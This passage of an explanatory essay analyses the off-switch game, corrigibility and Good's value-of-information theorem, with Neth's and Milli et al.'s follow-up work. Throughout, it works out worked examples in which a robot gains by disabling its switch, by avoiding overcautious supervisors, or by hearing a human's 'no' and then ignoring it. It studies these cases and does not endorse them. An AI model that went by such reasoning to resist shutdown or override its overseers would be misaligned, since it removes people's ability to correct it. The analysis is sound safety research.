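Suppose the robot thinks there is a 0.7 chance that the coffee is worth 10 to the woman and a 0.3 chance that it is worth −10. Then E[U] is 7 − 3 = 4, so the robot would rather act than switch off. Suppose also that she is sensible but sometimes careless, and approves 90% of good plans and 10% of bad ones. Asking is then worth 0.7 × 0.9 × 10 + 0.3 × 0.1 × (−10) = 6.3 − 0.3 = 6, and Δ is 6 − 4 = 2. Compared with simply acting, asking gains 2.7 from the bad plans she stops and loses 0.7 from the good ones she stops by mistake.

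Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative when the human never errs. They first remove the human to explain which features of the model make a positive Δ possible.

### A human and a bolt of lightning

The paper stresses two modelling choices: the robot works for the human's benefit, and it does not assume that it knows exactly what would benefit the human. According to the paper, the first choice lets the model distinguish between a person switching the robot off and a random event, such as lightning, doing the same.

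Our careless woman says yes to 66 plans in 100, including 63 of the 70 good ones and 3 of the 30 bad ones. Suppose a storm controlled the switch instead, and also let 66 plans in 100 go ahead, but stopped good and bad plans at the same rate. The plans that went ahead would be no better on average than the rest, so leaving the switch exposed to the storm would be worth 0.66 × 4 = 2.64, and Δ would fall from 2 to −1.36. The robot should therefore act without leaving its switch exposed.

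No other storm would make asking the better choice. If the chance of getting through is some fixed *p*, unrelated to U, asking is worth p × E[U]. That is never more than the value of acting when E[U] is positive, or the 0 for switching off when E[U] is negative. Asking can at best tie, and only if *p* is 0 or 1 or E[U] is exactly 0. The authors compare these ties to the indifference that Soares and colleagues found. Hadfield-Menell's one-player model gave the same result.

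The storm calculation uses only the plan's average value, so a robot certain that the coffee was worth 4 would get the same result as our robot, which thinks it is worth either 10 or −10. In planning models generally, an agent that can't learn more about its reward function can replace its uncertainty with the average and behave the same way. Its uncertainty matters only when it can learn from someone who knows more, as in the off-switch game, where the human has seen U.

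### The coffee robot and the robot in the game

In the story, the robot's payoff depends only on the coffee, whatever the woman wants, but in the game the robot shares her payoff. If the coffee is worth −10 to her, it is worth −10 to the robot, so the robot avoids that loss by being switched off. The game's design ensures this, because its table gives each outcome a single number for both players.

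The nearest thing to the coffee robot inside the game is a robot that is certain of U. Suppose it is sure that the coffee is worth 1 and that the woman would stop it one time in ten. Acting is worth 1, asking is worth 0.9, and Δ is −0.1, so it gains 0.1 by ignoring her, exactly as much as the coffee robot gained by disabling its switch. In general, for a robot that is certain of U,

Δ = −U × (1 − π(U)) if U is at least 0, and Δ = U × π(U) if U is negative.

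(The paper prints the two cases the wrong way round.) Neither expression can be above 0, and each equals 0 only if the woman will certainly make the right choice about the plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state as a corollary that a robot that is certain of U defers only to a human it believes never errs. Even then it gains nothing by asking, because it would do just as well by carrying out a good plan itself, or by switching itself off if the plan is bad.

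Certainty therefore has much the same effect in the game as a fixed goal has in the story. If the robot knows that the plan is good, it can only conclude from a press that she has made a mistake, even though its payoff depends entirely on her wishes. The paper adds that the robot could know her utility function perfectly and still need a switch, since she might know some fact about the world that makes the plan a disaster.

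Making the robot uncertain solves a problem that compensation could not. An indifferent agent won't give up anything to keep its button working, whereas our uncertain robot would give up as much as 2 to keep the woman able to say no. If the switch were broken and repairing it meant giving up less than that, the robot would have a reason to repair it, which is one of the things Soares and colleagues asked of a corrigible agent. The designer also doesn't have to work out a reward for shutting down and keep adjusting it, because the robot's reason to accept a press is the harm that the press prevents.

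The game leaves out the conflict that made the coffee story alarming, in which Russell's robot and the people in its way have different goals. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their two players to a company and an employee, but they note that an employee has interests of her own, whereas their game has no inherent misalignment between human and robot. Any misalignment in the model comes from the difficulty of writing the objective down. The robot's payoff is U even though nobody can write U down, so an engineer who wanted to build the robot would have to find some way to make U its payoff. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers what happens if the engineer gets this slightly wrong.

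Soares and colleagues had the same worry, that a machine given a flawed first version of its goal might act to keep the flaw. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that *The Off-Switch Game* and *Corrigibility* differ in what they assume the agent can believe. The agent in *Corrigibility* cannot learn anything more about its utility, and the model includes no human for it to learn from.

The robot and the human can still conflict even when their payoffs are the same. Wängberg and colleagues treat the game as non-cooperative because the two may disagree about what is good for the human. A robot that believes she is too irrational to judge this will prefer not to let her decide, even though its only purpose is to benefit her.

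The game also treats every press as a judgment on a particular plan. The robot accepts a press because the press suggests that its plan was bad, so its reason to accept is stronger the better it thinks the human judges plans. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) instead puts a separate shutdown instruction back into an assistance game, and lets the robot block the shutdown or cause it. There, as with an emergency stop, the value of shutting down does not depend on the robot's task.

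## Why would a robot that is unsure of its goal let itself be switched off?

Whether the robot should ask depends on how well the woman judges its plans, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues start with a perfect judge. Their *rational* human allows a plan if its value to her is at least 0 and stops it otherwise.

With this woman at the switch, they prove two things, which together make up their Theorem 1:

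1. Δ is never negative, so asking is never worse than the better of acting and switching off.
2. If the robot gives some probability to the plan being good for her and some to it being bad, Δ is above 0 and asking is strictly the best move.

### The proof

If U, the plan's value to her, is 10, she says yes and the robot receives 10. If U is −10, she says no and the robot receives 0. The robot always receives the larger of U and 0, written max(U, 0), so asking is worth the average of that quantity, E[max(U, 0)].

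The larger of U and 0 is never less than U, so its average is never less than E[U], the value of acting. It is never less than 0 either, so its average is never less than 0, the value of switching off. Putting these together,

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Δ is the left side minus the right, so it cannot be negative.

The second part follows from asking where the gain comes from. Compared with acting, asking changes the result only when the plan is bad, because her veto then turns a loss into 0. Compared with switching off, it changes the result only when the plan is good. Δ is the smaller of the two gains:

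Δ = min(Pr(U < 0) × average loss from a bad plan, Pr(U > 0) × average gain from a good one)

Both gains are above 0 whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. For the robot that gave the coffee a 0.7 chance of being worth 10 and a 0.3 chance of being worth −10, the two gains are 3 and 7. Asking is worth 7 and acting is worth 4, so Δ is 3. With the careless woman at the switch, Δ was 2, so her mistakes lowered Δ by 1.

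The robot gains from asking only if it is unsure whether U is above or below 0. Even a robot that is very unsure of the coffee's value, putting it anywhere between 5 and 50, has nothing to gain by asking, because it expects the woman to say yes in every case. The proof works for any pattern of beliefs that includes uncertainty about the sign of U, and the chance that the plan is bad can be as small as we like, as long as it isn't zero.

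### A hotel room for Alice

Russell illustrates the theorem in *Human Compatible* with a hotel booking. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, the philosopher Neth (2025) retells the example with Alice and her AI assistant, Rob. Rob can book Alice into an expensive hotel but doesn't know how she would feel about it. It considers every value of U between −40 and 60 equally likely.

Four tenths of the range lies below 0, with an average of −20, and six tenths lies above 0, with an average of 30. Booking without asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 20 = 10, so Rob would book if it couldn't ask. If Rob asks, Alice turns down every booking worth less than 0 to her, and asking is worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18. Δ is therefore 8, the expected loss that her refusals prevent (0.4 × 20). If Rob were certain that the hotel was worth exactly 10 to Alice, booking would still be worth 10, but Δ would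 be 0.

Neth also works out a case in which Rob's belief runs uniformly from −10 to 90, so it is 90% certain that Alice would like the hotel. Booking outright is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Rob still asks, but gains only 0.5 by asking.

### How strong is the reason?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plot how Δ changes when the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve. Such a belief has a mean, μ, which is the robot's best estimate of U, and a standard deviation, σ, which measures how far from that estimate the truth might lie. With a human who never errs,

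Δ = σ × φ(μ/σ) − |μ| × Φ(−|μ|/σ)

Here φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the share of the curve's area to the left of x. For a plan with a mean value of 1, the formula gives these results:

| Standard deviation | Chance that the plan is bad | Average loss if it is bad | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 2.85 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 31% | 1.28 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.53 | 0.08 |
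| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.19 | 0.004 |
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.06 | 0.000002 |

As the robot becomes surer, a bad plan becomes less likely, and the bad plans that remain are only slightly bad. These effects multiply, so Δ falls by a factor of more than 90 when the standard deviation falls from 2 to 0.5. The robot with a standard deviation of 0.5 still asks, but if the coffee cooled and lost 0.01 of its value while the robot waited for an answer, it would do better to act without asking.

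The plots are symmetrical around a mean of 0. If the robot's best estimate is −1 and its standard deviation is 2, Δ is again 0.40, but now it is the advantage of asking over switching off. This robot thinks the woman probably doesn't want coffee, but it offers her some anyway because she might, and the game has no penalty for an unwanted offer.

Theorem 1 therefore guarantees the sign of Δ but not its size. A designer who wants the robot to leave the switch alone even when disabling it would bring some gain needs Δ to be large, which requires the robot to remain seriously unsure whether its plan is good.

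### Good's theorem

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their reasoning "exactly analogous to the theorem of non-negative expected value of information". The usual source for that theorem is a 1967 note by the British statistician I. J. Good. As Torsell (2024) explains in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Good was responding to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on a lot of evidence to one based on a little, if each is correct given its evidence. Good answered that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of the choice that follows. Frank Ramsey had proved something similar in a note he never published, the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had argued for it in 1931, and L. J. Savage had proved it independently in 1954.

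Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* illustrates the theorem with another race. Horses A and B are equally likely to win. A bet on either pays 1 if the horse wins and loses 2 if it doesn't, so either bet is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5, and the best choice is not to bet. But A has a 3/4 chance of winning if it rains, B has a 3/4 chance if it's sunny, and an accurate weather report is free. After either report, one of the bets is worth 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.25. Choosing after hearing the report is therefore worth 0.25, while choosing now is worth 0.

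The general proof is almost as short. Someone who chooses now has to pick one action to suit every report she might have heard. Someone who hears the report first can pick a different action for each, and she is free to pick the same one every time. Waiting therefore can't be worse. In symbols, if E stands for a possible report,

Σ P(E) × max EU(action, given E) ≥ max Σ P(E) × EU(action, given E)

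The left side is the average value the agent gets by choosing the best action for each report, and the right side is the value of the one action that is best on average over all the reports. The two sides are equal only if one action is best whatever the report.

Alice's answer serves the same purpose as the weather report. Booking is worth 30 if she says yes and −20 if she says no, so an informed Rob would book after a yes and do nothing after a no. That is worth 18 on average, compared with 10 for the best action he could take without her answer. In Good's setting, the agent hears the report and then chooses for itself, but in the off-switch game Alice makes the choice. This difference doesn't matter as long as she never errs, because Rob would have made the same choice.

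Good's theorem needs several conditions:

- The information is free, which means that it costs nothing and also leaves the available actions and the value of their results as they were.
- Gathering it does not change how likely the various possibilities are.
- The agent gives each possibility one precise probability and maximises expected utility.
- The agent is certain that it will *conditionalise* on what it learns, which means revising its probabilities by Bayes's rule, and that it will then choose the action with the highest expected utility.

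In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz shows what happens without the first two. In one case, adapted from Bradley and Steele's *Can free evidence be bad?* (2016), you would rather read a crime novel than a biography, and somebody offers to tell you who the villain is. The offer costs nothing, but accepting would spoil the novel, so you sensibly decline.

In another case, a reliable predictor has guessed whether you will look out of the window to check for rain. If she guessed that you would look, she put $1 in a black box. Otherwise, she put $2 in a white box. You think either guess is equally likely. If you don't look, you take the white box and expect $1. If you do look, you become convinced that she predicted it, so you take the black box, which before looking you expect to be worth only $0.50. Schwarz's reasoning assumes that an action should be judged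 by what it can bring about, and looking can't change what is already in the boxes.

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that the guarantee breaks down in strategic settings where actions change how probable the possibilities are, which could matter for a theorem about a game. The off-switch game avoids this problem because Nature fixes U before the robot moves and the human answers according to U alone. But Neth points out that Rob's proposal might change a real Alice's preferences, and somebody who had never wanted an expensive hotel may well start to want one when her assistant suggests it. He leaves this possibility aside and concentrates on the conditions on how the agent reasons.

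### Agents that would rather not know

Neth objects that a machine may not value learning, and he gives three ways this could happen. The first involves agents that pay special attention to the worst that could happen. His main example is risk-weighted expected utility, a theory that the philosopher Lara Buchak has defended as a better description of many people's preferences. Such an agent starts from the worst possible outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by some function of its probability, such as the square. An ordinary agent would use the probability itself.

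Suppose a cautious robot squares the probability of a good outcome when it values a plan. If a plan has a 0.9 chance of being worth 10 and a 0.1 chance of being worth −10, the robot values acting at −10 + 0.9² × 20 = 6.2. An adviser who is right four times out of five then judges the plan. Out of 100 such plans, he would object to 18 of the 90 good ones and 8 of the 10 bad ones. A plan he objects to still has an 18/26 chance of being good, so an ordinary robot would go ahead with it. The cautious robot values going ahead at −10 + (18/26)² × 20, or about −0.4, so it gives up the plan.

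If the cautious robot listens to the adviser, it can expect 72 good results, 2 bad ones and 26 cancellations out of 100. It values this prospect at −10 + 0.98² × 10 + 0.72² × 10, or about 4.8. Acting before the adviser can speak is worth 6.2 to it, so it prefers to do that. Neth explains that such agents give extra weight to the risk of misleading evidence. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, go further and argue that if this kind of caution is rational, avoiding evidence can be commendable even as a way of forming beliefs.

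Other agents refuse information because their probabilities are imprecise. An agent that knows too little to settle on one probability might use a range, say 0.2 to 0.6. Learning something can then widen the range, an effect called *dilation*. Grünwald (2014) shows in *When Ignorance is Bliss* how ignoring information avoids it.

Suppose our robot is confident that the coffee has a 0.7 chance of being worth 10 and a 0.3 chance of being worth −10, so acting is worth 4. The woman answers truthfully, but in a language the robot doesn't know. It hears one of two words and can't put any probability on which of them means yes. Whichever word it hears, the probability that she wants the coffee could then be anything from 0 to 1. If the robot judges each action by the worst probability in that range, acting looks worth −10, so it switches itself off, which is worth 0. Because it can foresee this,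 it would rather act without listening, which is worth 4. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (2014) gives a general condition under which a robot using a worst-case rule does best, judged in advance, by ignoring what it observes.

The remaining possibility, which Neth discovered, affects even agents that have precise probabilities and maximise expected utility. Such an agent can doubt that it will revise its beliefs correctly. In Neth's example, Ann knows that a fair coin will be tossed twice. She can bet on the second toss, winning 1 or losing 2, or play safe, and she can see the first toss before deciding. Seeing it should make no difference, but Ann thinks there is a probability ε that she will commit the gambler's fallacy and, having seen heads, become 90% confident of tails. She would then make a bet that is really worth −0.5. Seeing the toss is therefore worth −ε/2, so she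 does better not to look.

The same can happen when the information is useful. Suppose the coin has an unknown bias, and after seeing one head Ann should give the next a probability of 2/3. A small bet on heads, which wins or loses 1, is then worth 1/3. But she gives probability ε to overreacting and making a bigger bet, which wins 2 or loses 10 and is worth −2. Looking is therefore worth (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε, and she should refuse to look if ε is more than 1/7. This holds even if she would never overreact, because her decision depends on the probability she gives to overreacting. Neth compares her to Odysseus, who also had to plan around what he might do after hearing the Sirens.

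Neth proves that if an agent gives any probability at all to failing to conditionalise, there is some choice before which it should refuse free information. The proof assumes that outcomes come in fine enough grades of value and that the agent's errors don't tend to point towards the truth. But some departures from conditionalising are harmless. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended Good's result to agents that use Richard Jeffrey's rule to update on uncertain evidence, such as a glimpse of a cloth by candlelight.

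### Why a machine would doubt its own updating

Neth thinks a capable machine ought to have such doubts, because any physical system can malfunction and a sufficiently advanced one would know this about itself. He also argues that exact updating is too much work.

To see why, suppose Rob describes Alice by 30 yes-or-no facts, such as whether she is tired, whether she is travelling for work and whether her firm is paying. These facts can combine in more than a billion (2³⁰) ways. When Alice says she is tired, Rob can use the direct method to update the probability that she wants the hotel. He adds up the probabilities of all the combinations in which she is tired, adds up those in which she is tired and wants the hotel, and divides the second total by the first. With 300 facts, there are more combinations than atoms in the observable universe.

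Better methods often avoid most of the work by using the fact that many things have no bearing on one another, but they can't always do so. In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that conditionalising is *NP-hard* in Bayesian networks, which are diagrams showing which facts directly influence which. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in a certain large class, and nobody knows a method that solves all the problems in that class in a reasonable time. Neth adds that no program can conditionalise correctly in every case when the facts are quantities that vary continuously.

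Real machines would therefore approximate, which is itself NP-hard in general. Neth argues that even a good approximation is not enough, because Good's theorem requires certainty that the agent will update correctly, and his own result applies to any doubt, however small. Suppose an agent should assign an event a probability of 0.60 after hearing a piece of news, but might assign it 0.62. A bet that wins 39 if the event happens and loses 61 if it doesn't is worth 0.60 × 39 − 0.40 × 61 = −1, but at 0.62 it appears to be worth 1. An agent that thinks it might make this mistake has a reason not to hear the news.

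The example also shows the limit of Neth's claim. The slip changes the agent's choice only because the stakes fall between the right probability and the wrong one, and at most other stakes it would make no difference. Neth proves that there is some choice before which a doubtful agent should refuse free information, but he says explicitly that such an agent should often accept it. We still need to know whether the robot's choice about its off switch is one of the exceptions.

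### Do we have to build such agents?

A referee for *Philosophical Studies*, which accepted Neth's paper, suggested that if it is risky to build machines that follow these other decision theories, we could choose not to and accept machines that are insensitive to risk and ambiguity. Neth calls this reasonable but answers that many people are sensitive to both and might want an AI agent to share their attitude. He considers it a significant drawback if the agent can't.

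This drawback looks small in the off-switch game. If Alice hates gambling on hotels, her answer will reflect that, so Rob can respect her dislike by asking and does not need to be cautious itself. Neth's argument would be stronger for a machine that often has to act without consulting anyone, since it would have to apply Alice's attitude to gambling on her behalf.

But the referee's reply doesn't help with doubts about updating, because engineers can't choose to give a machine unlimited computing power. They could perhaps make it certain that it conditionalises, but the certainty would be misplaced. Neth notes that an agent which assigns probability 0 to a failure to conditionalise, and does conditionalise, will keep that probability at 0 whatever it learns. Such a machine could not recognise evidence that something had gone wrong with it.

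### What is left of the theorem

How much Neth's objection damages Theorem 1 depends on what happens after the human answers, as he acknowledges in a footnote. Her answer might take effect automatically, as when pressing the switch cuts the power, or the robot might only hear her answer and then decide what to do. Neth says an aversion to information gives the robot a reason to refuse only in the second case.

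Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' rules describe the first, and under them the theorem requires much weaker assumptions than Good's, because the proof compared the moves at each value of U without using probabilities. For every value, asking gives max(U, 0), which is at least as much as acting or switching off gives. A robot therefore has a reason to ask even if it doesn't maximise expected utility, as long as it avoids any option that is worse in some cases and better in none.

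We can check this with the agents that preferred not to know. If the adviser never errs and his veto is final, a cautious robot that asks gets 10 in nine cases out of ten and 0 in the tenth. It values asking at 0.9² × 10 = 8.1 and acting without asking at 6.2, a gain of 1.9. An ordinary robot with the same beliefs would gain only 1, so caution makes asking more attractive. The robot that doesn't know the woman's language doesn't need to understand her if she has her hand on the switch, so asking is worth 7 to it instead of 4. A robot that doubts its ability to update doesn't need to update, because she has already settled what happens.

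If the robot only hears the answer, its doubts do affect whether it should listen. Suppose Rob gives a probability ε to drawing the wrong conclusion, so that it books after a no and cancels after a yes. With U uniform from −40 to 60, listening is worth 18(1 − ε) − 8ε = 18 − 26ε, which stays above the 10 it gets from booking outright until ε reaches about 31%. With U uniform from −10 to 90, listening is worth 40.5 − 41ε, and booking outright is better once ε exceeds about 1.2%. In general, Rob should refuse to listen when ε is larger than Δ divided by the average absolute value of U. For the bell-curve robot with a standard deviation of 0.5, the limit is about 0.4%. Small doubts are therefore enough to stop a nearly sure robot from listening, while a seriously unsure robot would need very large ones.

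Many orders to stop a machine are given in words, which it must interpret before it can obey, and Neth's objection applies to those orders. His argument also undermines the comparison with Good's theorem, and so any general expectation that a machine unsure of people's wishes will always seek more information about them. Theorem 1 still holds for a switch that works without the robot's cooperation, as long as the person holding it never errs. If she would veto even one good plan, asking her is no longer always at least as good as not asking. Neth's other objection, that her answers may mislead the robot, starts from this possibility.

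## What if the human makes mistakes?

The robot never loses by asking a person who always judges its plans correctly. As an example of someone who doesn't, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a toddler riding to preschool in a driverless car with no adult on board. They think it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch. The car can be nearly certain that it should drive safely to school. Something might be wrong with its driving, but a toddler could hardly work out what, so her pressing the switch is almost no evidence that the car should stop. The researchers add that the argument clearly would not apply to an adult with a physical disability, because the problem is the child's limited reasoning.

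Most people who might hold a switch fall somewhere between the toddler and the perfect judge. To find out how good their judgment has to be, we need a model of their mistakes.

### Mistakes that become rarer as the stakes rise

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a *noisily rational* human, who usually chooses the better option and seldom gets an important choice wrong. She lets a plan worth U go ahead with probability

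π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The formula gives an S-shaped logistic curve that rises from near 0 for terrible plans, through one half at U = 0, to nearly 1 for excellent ones. β sets how error-prone she is. When β is close to 0 she judges almost perfectly, and when it is very large her decision is close to a coin toss.

The careless woman from earlier, who approved 90% of the plans worth 10 and 10% of those worth −10, fits this curve with a β of about 4.6. She would approve only 55% of plans worth 1, but more than 99% of plans worth 30.

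Theorem 2 gives the incentive to defer when the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(correction)

A correction happens when the human overrules what the robot would have done without her. If μ is positive, the robot would have acted, so a correction is a veto. If μ is negative, the robot would have switched itself off, so a correction is an approval. The second term is therefore what the robot would lose if corrections came at random, as they did when a storm controlled the switch in our earlier example.

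The first term is what the robot gains because her corrections are not random. π′ is the slope of her curve, or how quickly her probability of approving a plan rises with the plan's value, and E[π′] is the average slope over the values the robot thinks U might take. The term is positive if she is more likely to approve better plans, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty.

The proof relies on a fact about bell curves, that the average of U × π(U) equals μ × E[π] + σ² × E[π′]. This is the value of asking. If μ is positive, we subtract μ, the value of acting, and are left with σ² × E[π′] − μ × (1 − E[π]), where 1 − E[π] is the probability of a veto. If μ is negative, we subtract 0 and the remaining μ × E[π] is the cost of her approvals. (The paper's proof sketch swaps the two cases, but the theorem is right.)

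For a plan with a mean value of 1 and a woman with a β of 1, who would veto a plan worth exactly 1 about 27% of the time, the terms come out as follows:

| Standard deviation | Gain from her judgment | Loss as if at random | Δ | Δ if she never erred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.42 | 0.41 | 1.01 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.30 | −0.13 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.28 | −0.23 | 0.004 |

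As the robot becomes more certain, the gain from her judgment shrinks quickly, while the loss from her mistakes hardly changes. Her mistakes barely matter in the top row, where the robot is very unsure. In the bottom two rows, they outweigh the small gain from her judgment, so the robot does better not to ask.

If β is 0, the formula becomes the one we used for a woman who never errs. A toddler whose presses have nothing to do with the driving has a slope of 0 and vetoes half of all plans, so Δ is −|μ|/2. A car that thinks the trip is worth 100 would expect to lose 50 by giving the toddler the switch. If μ is exactly 0, the second term is 0, so a robot with no idea whether to act should ask anyone whose answers are slightly better than chance.

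### What if Alice says no by mistake?

Suppose now that Rob, the assistant deciding whether to book a hotel, understands Alice perfectly, but she gives the wrong answer with probability ε, however much is at stake. A mistake does the same harm whoever makes it, so the limits are the same as when Rob might misunderstand her. When the hotel's value could be anything from −40 to 60, asking is worth 18 − 26ε, and Rob should ask as long as fewer than about 31% of her answers are wrong. In the case from Neth where the range is −10 to 90, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, and Rob should ask only if fewer than about 1.2% are wrong. A switch that cuts the power protects Alice from Rob's misunderstandings but not from her own mistakes, because it carries out whatever she decides.

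Neth expects some readers to find even 1% too pessimistic, but he points out that making Rob more confident produces a similar case for any error rate above zero. If the value ran from −1 to 99, for example, one wrong answer in 10,000 would be enough.

Neth considers errors that don't require Alice to be foolish. A poor connection might turn a yes into a no, an error in the channel that engineers could perhaps fix. Alice might also lie about what she wants, or deceive herself. Neth rejects hard-wiring the robot to ignore these possibilities, because a machine that thinks people never mislead would be seriously hampered in many tasks, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy.

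The 1.2% limit depends heavily on the assumption that Alice is as likely to misjudge a wonderful hotel as a mediocre one. If she is noisily rational with a β of 5, she makes a mistake about 6% of the time, but mostly about hotels worth close to 0 to her. The average mistake then loses her 5, compared with 41 when errors are random. Asking is worth 40.19, so Rob should ask. It would stop asking only if β rose to about 6.6, when she would be wrong about 8% of the time. Whether a person is reliable enough for a robot to consult therefore depends on how much she loses by her mistakes as well as how often she makes them.

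### Asking her and then ignoring her

Neth uses this case to distinguish *learning*, in which Rob hears Alice's answer and then decides, from *deferring*, in which her answer determines what Rob does. A robot that defers gives up the option of booking after Alice says no, so Good's theorem covers only learning.

Suppose Alice errs 2% of the time and the hotel's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between −10 and 90. Deferring is worth 40.5 − 0.82 = 39.68, slightly less than the 40 Rob gets from booking outright. If Rob can hear her answer and then decide, it also gets 40, because it will book whatever she says. Out of 1,000 such proposals, Alice would turn down 98 of the 100 hotels she dislikes and 18 of the 900 she likes, so when Rob hears a no, there is an 84% chance that she dislikes the hotel. But the hotels she dislikes are worth −5 to her on average and those she likes are worth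 45, so the average value of booking after a no is still about 2.8.

Rob correctly thinks Alice probably meant no, but it books the hotel anyway because not booking would be a great loss if she didn't. Rob satisfies every condition of Good's theorem and would never turn down the chance to hear her opinion, so checking only whether it consults people would not reveal the problem. Neth says that for anyone who wanted a working off switch, listening to Alice and then ignoring her is as bad as booking without asking.

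When the human's error rate is above 1.2%, Rob does better by learning from the human's answer and then deciding for itself than by deferring to it. Rob stops preferring to defer at this same rate, because deferring makes Rob worse off only if there is an answer it would do better to ignore.

### Which mistakes matter?

The logistic curve and the constant error rate are only two of the ways a person might go wrong. Wängberg and colleagues wanted an analysis that would work for any belief and any pattern of error. Because the human has only two possible answers, any irrationality amounts to some probability of giving the worse one. They therefore replace the fallible human with one of two perfectly rational players, chosen by Nature. One wants what is good for the human, so the robot has no conflict with it. The other wants the exact opposite, so whatever it gains the robot loses.

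This reduces the robot's choice to five numbers, which we can write as follows:

- *p*, the probability that the plan is good
- *G*, the average gain from a good plan
- *L*, the average loss from a bad plan
- *v*, the probability that she vetoes a good plan
- *r*, the probability that she vetoes a bad plan

Acting is worth pG − (1 − p)L. Asking is worth p(1 − v)G − (1 − p)(1 − r)L, because only the plans she lets through count. Subtracting one from the other, the robot does better to act without asking when

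p × v × G > (1 − p) × r × L

The left side is the gain she would lose by vetoing good plans, and the right side is the loss she would avoid by vetoing bad ones. The chance that she approves a bad plan matters only through *r*, because when she approves one, the robot does what it would have done anyway.

Suppose the robot gives the coffee a 0.7 chance of being worth 10 and a 0.3 chance of being worth −10. If the woman approves every good plan and four out of five bad ones, asking her gives up nothing on good plans and avoids an expected loss of 0.6 on bad ones, so the robot should ask. If she stops every bad plan but also 45% of the good ones, asking her gives up an expected 3.15 to avoid an expected loss of 3, so the robot should act without asking. A robot that leans towards acting therefore has a reason to avoid overcautious supervisors but not lax ones. This is a problem because people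 who guard against rare disasters are usually cautious on purpose.

If a robot leans towards switching itself off, the human's harmful errors are mistaken approvals. It should ask her only if the expected gain from her correct approvals, p(1 − v)G, is greater than the expected loss from her mistaken ones, (1 − p)(1 − r)L.

The five numbers are less general than Wängberg and colleagues suggest, because multiplying *v* by *G* assumes that Alice is as likely to veto an excellent plan as a barely good one. The noisily rational Alice with a β of 5 vetoes nearly 4% of the good hotels, which are worth 45 on average. The formula therefore puts the gain she wrongly vetoes at about 1.6, far more than its estimate of 0.36 for the loss she prevents, and implies that Rob should book without asking. But she mostly vetoes hotels that are barely good, so the gain she wrongly vetoes is actually about 0.2,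 the loss she prevents is about 0.4, and Rob should ask. Comparing wrongly vetoed gains with rightly vetoed losses gives the correct answer for any pattern of error, as long as we add up the actual gains and losses instead of multiplying averages.

### When disobedience serves people better

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) that a robot that sometimes disobeys can be better for the person it serves, although Rob's case makes disobedience look like a defect. They agree that a car should let its owner take over when it is driving too fast in the snow, but say it shouldn't let a child switch it to manual by accident. Three of the four researchers had worked on the off-switch game.

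In Milli and colleagues' model, the human gives the robot an order in each of many rounds, and the robot decides whether to follow it. Both want what is best for the human, who knows her own preferences but is only noisily rational, so she sometimes gives the wrong order. The robot can learn her preferences only from her orders. Milli and colleagues compare a blindly obedient robot with robots that estimate her preferences from all her orders so far and then do whatever is best according to that estimate. They call the extra reward these robots earn over the obedient one the *autonomy advantage*.

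A simple example shows where the advantage comes from. Suppose a woman always prefers coffee to tea but orders the wrong one on 20% of mornings. The robot knows this error rate but initially considers both preferences equally likely. After ten mornings she has ordered coffee eight times and tea twice, so the odds that she prefers coffee are 4⁶, or 4,096 to 1. If she orders tea on the eleventh morning, the odds are still 1,024 to 1 in favour of coffee, so the robot brings coffee and is almost certainly right. An obedient robot would keep bringing the wrong drink on 20% of mornings, however many orders it had seen.

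Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and that it always obeys only if the human never errs. As it learns what she wants, it comes to follow her orders only when they are right. The less rational she is, the greater its eventual advantage over the obedient robot, but the longer it takes to learn, because her orders are poorer evidence of what she wants.

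This robot is always willing to hear an order but is never bound to obey it, so it learns in Neth's sense without deferring. The proof therefore gives no reason to expect the robot to allow a switch that can turn it off without its consent.

The proofs also assume that the robot's model of the human is correct, which Milli and colleagues say is almost certainly false for anything as complicated as human preferences. They tested the effects of an incorrect model using simulated humans whose preferences covered ten features of the available actions. In each round, the human chose among ten actions, with a β of 2.

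The robots in these experiments used *maximum likelihood*, which means they picked the preferences that would have made the human's orders most probable. A wrong value of β doesn't change how such a robot behaves, because it only rescales the robot's estimate of her preferences and leaves the same action best. It can change the behavior of the theoretically optimal robot, which also weighs its initial beliefs. The maximum-likelihood robot is also at least as obedient to the first order as any other robot of this kind, and refuses it only if no preferences could make the order the best choice.

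Missing features did more damage than extra ones. A robot that tracked fewer features than the human cared about disobeyed more than it should have, and its autonomy advantage could become negative, meaning she would have been better off with a blindly obedient robot. A robot that tracked extra, irrelevant features was more obedient than it needed to be but still did better than the blindly obedient one. Milli and colleagues write that the autonomy advantage "can easily become the rebellion regret".

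Suppose the woman in the coffee example orders herbal tea on the eleventh morning because her doctor has told her to give up caffeine. If the robot's model doesn't include caffeine or doctors, what it accurately learned over the previous ten mornings will lead it to give odds of 1,024 to 1 that she has made a slip, and it will wrongly bring her coffee.

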